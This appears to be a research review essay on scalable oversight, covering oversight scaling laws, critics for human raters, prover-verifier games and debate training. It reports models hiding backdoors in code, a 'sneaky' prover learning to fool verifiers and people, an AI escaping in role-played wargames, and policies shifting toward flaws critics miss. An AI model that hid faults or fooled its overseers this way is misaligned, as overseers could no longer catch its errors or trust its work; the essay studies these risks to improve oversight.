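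The danger is that the policy's mistakes become too subtle for the critic to find, and its silence starts to look like approval. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the difference in ability grows. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. If the opponent's rating is A and the overseer's is O, the chance that the overseer wins is

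1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point disadvantage leaves it with 9%.

The researchers then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. On that scale, people would prefer a model with a 400-point lead about 91% of the time. These are the estimated chances of successful oversight at that distance:

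| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. At 51.7% accuracy, the judge has almost no useful information left.

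The estimates assume a chain of models, rather than a single weak model checking a strong one. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and the number of steps is chosen to give the best result. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance of success each would give a 51% chance overall.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a critic's work. One model put a hidden fault in a competition-level program so that it still passed its original tests but failed on an input the model had chosen. The overseer then judged whether the program was suspicious. Better models succeeded more often at hiding faults, while overseers improved more slowly. The better models' programs were more likely to pass the tests and fail on the chosen input, as intended, but their faults weren't harder to spot.

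Even the strongest models didn't clearly succeed more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate appears to depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested. Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines would stay straight and that the steps in a chain would be independent. I would therefore give little weight to the exact percentages. Their finding that the effect of a difference in ability depends on the task is more useful. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did, the opposite of Backdoor Code.

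No people took part in these games, and the overseers didn't write critiques for anyone. The researchers note that the hidden faults were often obvious to humans. A weak critic with a competent human reader could therefore do better than the same critic alone, at least on faults like these.

### Critics and policies in 2026

It is hard to find published tests in which current critics check current models for mistakes and people make the final judgment. The closest recent evidence is from Yang and colleagues, who found that the share of known bugs caught rose 24 points from Claude Opus 4.6 (February) to Claude Opus 5 (July). Both models worked without human raters.

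That is a large improvement, but it was measured on a fixed set of bugs. A developer also needs to know how the policy's mistakes changed over the same period. If the newer model writes code with fewer and subtler bugs, its critic could catch a smaller share of them than the older critic caught of the older model's bugs.

Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by having models of each size criticise answers from models of each size. A developer could do the same with several generations of its models. Testing one critic on answers from successive generations would show how quickly it falls behind newer models, and having each model criticise its own answers would show whether critics were keeping up. Adding human raters would show how much any improvement in the critiques improves the final verdict.

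### What more computing can make up for

Running a critic several times helps only if it can sometimes find the flaw. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding it and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will find it 65% of the time. Attempts by one model are unlikely to be independent, so extra attempts usually add less than this calculation suggests.

When a model writes several critiques, someone also has to recognise the successful one. In the 2022 study, showing a person eight critiques worked better than showing one that the model had selected from eight, which worked better than showing a single unselected critique. The model could partly sort its own critiques, but less well than a person. Even with eight critiques, the model seemed worse at explaining flaws in summaries than at detecting them.

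Using more compute to generate answers from the policy can undo some of the benefit of critiques. When Saunders and colleagues used critiques to choose the best answer from a set, sets of four gave better results than sets of two, but sets of eight may have been slightly worse than sets of four. The results were noisy, but there is reason to expect a decline, because a larger set is more likely to include an answer with a serious flaw that the critic misses. That answer can then be chosen over sound ones that received minor complaints.

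More compute can't supply missing information, such as what the user meant by an ambiguous request. It also can't make a rater understand a correct critique, as the logic debates showed. Using it to run a program or search for a document can help where another critique from the same model wouldn't, because the result comes from the program or document rather than from the model.

A developer can run a critic twenty times on each of several answers with known flaws to see whether it misses a flaw only sometimes or every time. If it finds the flaw in some runs, more attempts and better sorting of the critiques should help. If it misses the flaw in all twenty, the developer would do better to try a different model, a test or a specialist.

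## Training a model on the judgements of assisted raters

Developers give raters a critic so that their judgements will train a better policy, but most studies measure only whether assisted raters judge a fixed set of answers more accurately. They don't test whether a policy trained on those judgements writes better answers.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that training a model on the judgements of assisted raters would improve it, but warned that a critic's consistent biases could make training worse. They wrote that the ideal test would compare the code of two policies, one trained on ratings from contractors with critiques and the other on ratings from contractors without them, but they considered it too expensive.

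### How better labels can produce a worse policy

In an invented example, raters label 1,000 pairs of programs by choosing the better program in each pair, and 100 of the choices depend on noticing a security flaw. Raters without help choose correctly 70% of the time in both kinds of pair. Raters with a critic choose correctly 98% of the time in the 900 ordinary pairs, but only 20% of the time in the other 100, because the critic doesn't recognise the security flaw and praises the tidier program.

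If the reward model learns these rates exactly, the formula for predicting preferences gives the better program a lead of ln(P/(1 − P)) points, where P is how often raters chose it:

| Raters | Correct labels | Lead in ordinary pairs | Lead in security pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 700 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| With the critic | 902 | 3.89 | −1.39 |

The unaided raters make many more mistakes, but these are scattered, so the secure program still scores higher. The assisted raters' labels are far more accurate overall, but a policy trained on them learns to write insecure code.

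Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) say on OpenAI's alignment blog that reward models trained on millions of human judgements can learn unintended biases, such as a preference for flattery or for superficial features of style.

There is also recent evidence that help can concentrate raters' mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions that come up when people oversee AI, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet with a short reason for each, or worked through a task that Gemini had split into parts and partly filled in. The researchers took the most common answer from three raters, and compared it with what each model answered on its own:

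| What raters saw | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Task split up by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but assisted raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The published figures imply that 59% of the unassisted raters' mistakes were on questions that Sonnet also got wrong, compared with 72% for raters who saw Sonnet's answers.

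On dangerous plans, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and to 84.9% with Gemini's split tasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. Training a policy on the assisted labels would therefore reward dangerous plans more often. Shi and colleagues didn't train such a policy, and they caution that their comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused all of the difference.

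### When the flaws move

Training also changes the answers that raters see. Another invented example shows why this matters. A policy's code has two types of flaw: type A is a bug in a single line, and type B comes from the way several functions interact. Raters alone catch half of each. With a critic they catch 90% of type A but only 40% of type B, because its comments draw their attention to single lines. If 80% of the flaws are type A, the critic raises detection from 50% to

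0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Type A flaws now get past the raters 10% of the time and type B flaws 60% of the time, so training favours programs with type B flaws. If all the flaws become type B, assisted raters catch 40% of them, fewer than they would catch without the critic. With these numbers, the critic helps only while type A makes up more than a fifth of the flaws.

The policy might instead simply stop making type A mistakes, which would be a real improvement. The table shows both outcomes for 1,000 answers that start with 100 flaws, ignoring false alarms:

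| | Flaws present | Found by assisted raters | Missed by assisted raters | Found by raters alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 A, 20 B | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Type A flaws disappear | 20 B | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Type A flaws become type B | 100 B | 40 | 60 | 50 |

In the last row, the policy has as many flaws as before, but assisted raters miss three times as many of them. They therefore report half as many, and the policy seems to have improved.

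Unaided spot checks would expose this. Raters without the critic would still find 50 flaws per 1,000 answers, but they would find only 10 if the type A flaws had gone. A sample of 200 answers would usually be enough to tell these cases apart, since the raters would find about ten flaws in one and two in the other. Showing that the critic had begun to make raters worse would take thousands of answers, because the difference is only between 50 and 40 per 1,000. Spot checks also miss whatever unaided raters miss, and training can produce more of those flaws, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded programs for passing easy tests.

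The developer could also retrain the critic on the new policy's answers. If this raised detection of type B flaws to 90%, assisted raters would miss 10 of the 100 instead of 60. But the critic can learn about type B only from examples that somebody has recognised. Once the developer knows about the type, contractors can insert such bugs deliberately, as they did for CriticGPT. Further training of the policy may then favour a type C, so retraining and spot checks have to continue while the policy is changing.

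*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) similarly found that the more lies an automated detector missed during labelling, the more the trained policy lied.

### Retraining the checker every round

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a checker and then tested how well people could judge the results. They used two models from the GPT-4 family: a larger prover, which wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a smaller verifier, which scored how convincing each solution was. In the main experiment, the verifier was pre-trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover.

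Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

The sneaky solutions then went into the verifier's next training set, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

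In one sneaky solution, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution incorrectly divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25, then rounds up to four gallons. The correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. Everything after the mistake follows logically, and a hurried reader could easily miss it.

Retraining generally made the verifier harder to fool. When the researchers trained separate provers to attack verifiers from different rounds, the later verifiers generally took more training to beat. After the first round, no attack beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation within the 8,000 steps allowed. Verifiers with a thousandth could still be beaten for several rounds. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes.

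#### What happened when people checked the solutions

The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors saw no scores or critiques, and nobody told them whether they had judged correctly.

A prover trained only to reach the right answer did best at maths, but it solved each problem in several ways at once and its writing eventually became almost unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging such solutions as when judging those from less heavily trained models.

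Over the rounds, people became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they could judge them as well as the starting model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. But it improved at maths only about half as much as the prover trained for correctness alone. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposes avoiding this loss by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that they are easy to check.

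People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. This result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. If it holds, a model can learn to fool people by practising on a much smaller model. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such a model to produce subtle errors for training critics.

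The main result is encouraging for producing answers that people can check, but the training relied on known correct answers, and raters are most needed where no correct answers are known. The researchers also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which is closer to ordinary training on ratings. They continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. This generally took longer in later rounds, so the verifier improved, but the pilot found no significant change in how accurately people judged the solutions.

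### Training models to argue

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, without using correct answers. Two copies of the model argued about stories that the judge couldn't read, and each received a reward based on how confident the judge was in its side. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model as a consultant, which argued alone for an assigned answer.

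The judge in both cases was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. No people judged the newly trained debaters.

On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated earlier transcripts. Training the consultant increased how often the judge sided with it from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

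A judge can accept more wrong answers without its accuracy changing, if it also accepts more right ones. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time, and the judge's average accuracy was 68%. If accuracy stayed at that level throughout, the share of right answers the judge accepted would have risen from 54% to 68%, and the share of wrong ones from 18% to 32%. A policy trained this way would get credit for nearly twice as many wrong answers. The estimate is rough, and the judge may have been unusually sceptical at first because the small model's style was unfamiliar.

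Having an opponent changed what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Trained consultants quoted fewer, and 98% of the material in their second speeches repeated quotations from their first. A second judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the first judge had (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), apparently because the consultants had learned arguments that worked on the first judge in particular.

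This supports the case for training critics against an opponent. It is weaker evidence about human raters, who may have different weaknesses from GPT-4. The verdicts were also not used to train a policy that answers users' questions.

### The comparison nobody seems to have published

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have trained two policies that differ only in whether their raters had a critic. Jain and colleagues describe a better training signal as one of their aims, but they measured only the accuracy of the verdicts.

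In several projects, human ratings and written critiques help a model to judge, so the results provide little evidence about models helping people. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with critiques derived from people's comments. For *MM-RLHF* (2025), people wrote short comments, which GPT-4o then expanded, and a reward model learned to write similar critiques before scoring.

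*RLHS* (2025) describes showing evaluators a simulation of what would happen after a user followed an AI consultant's advice, then training the consultant on their feedback. This served users better than training on immediate reactions, both in simulations and in experiments with people. It is the best sign so far that giving evaluators more information can improve the trained model as well as the ratings. But a simulated outcome is more like the result of running a program than like a critique, which can be wrong about what the program does.

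To compare a policy trained on assisted ratings directly with one trained on unaided ratings, researchers would need to give both groups of raters the same number of paid hours, not the same number of answers, since reading critiques takes time that unaided raters could spend on more ratings. They would have to evaluate both policies on something neither group had influenced, such as hidden tests. They would also need several rounds of rating and training, because any shift toward flaws the critic misses would show up only after the first round.

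#### Do developers already use assisted ratings?

The clearest statement from a developer is still OpenAI's June 2024 announcement that it was starting to use models like CriticGPT in its rating process. OpenAI gave no results, and Trębacz and colleagues' later assessment of CriticGPT casts doubt on whether this version played a large part.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) go further in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, stating that there is "no documented case" of leading AI companies using scalable oversight methods in production. They reviewed published work, so they could have missed a company that gave its raters a critic without telling anyone.
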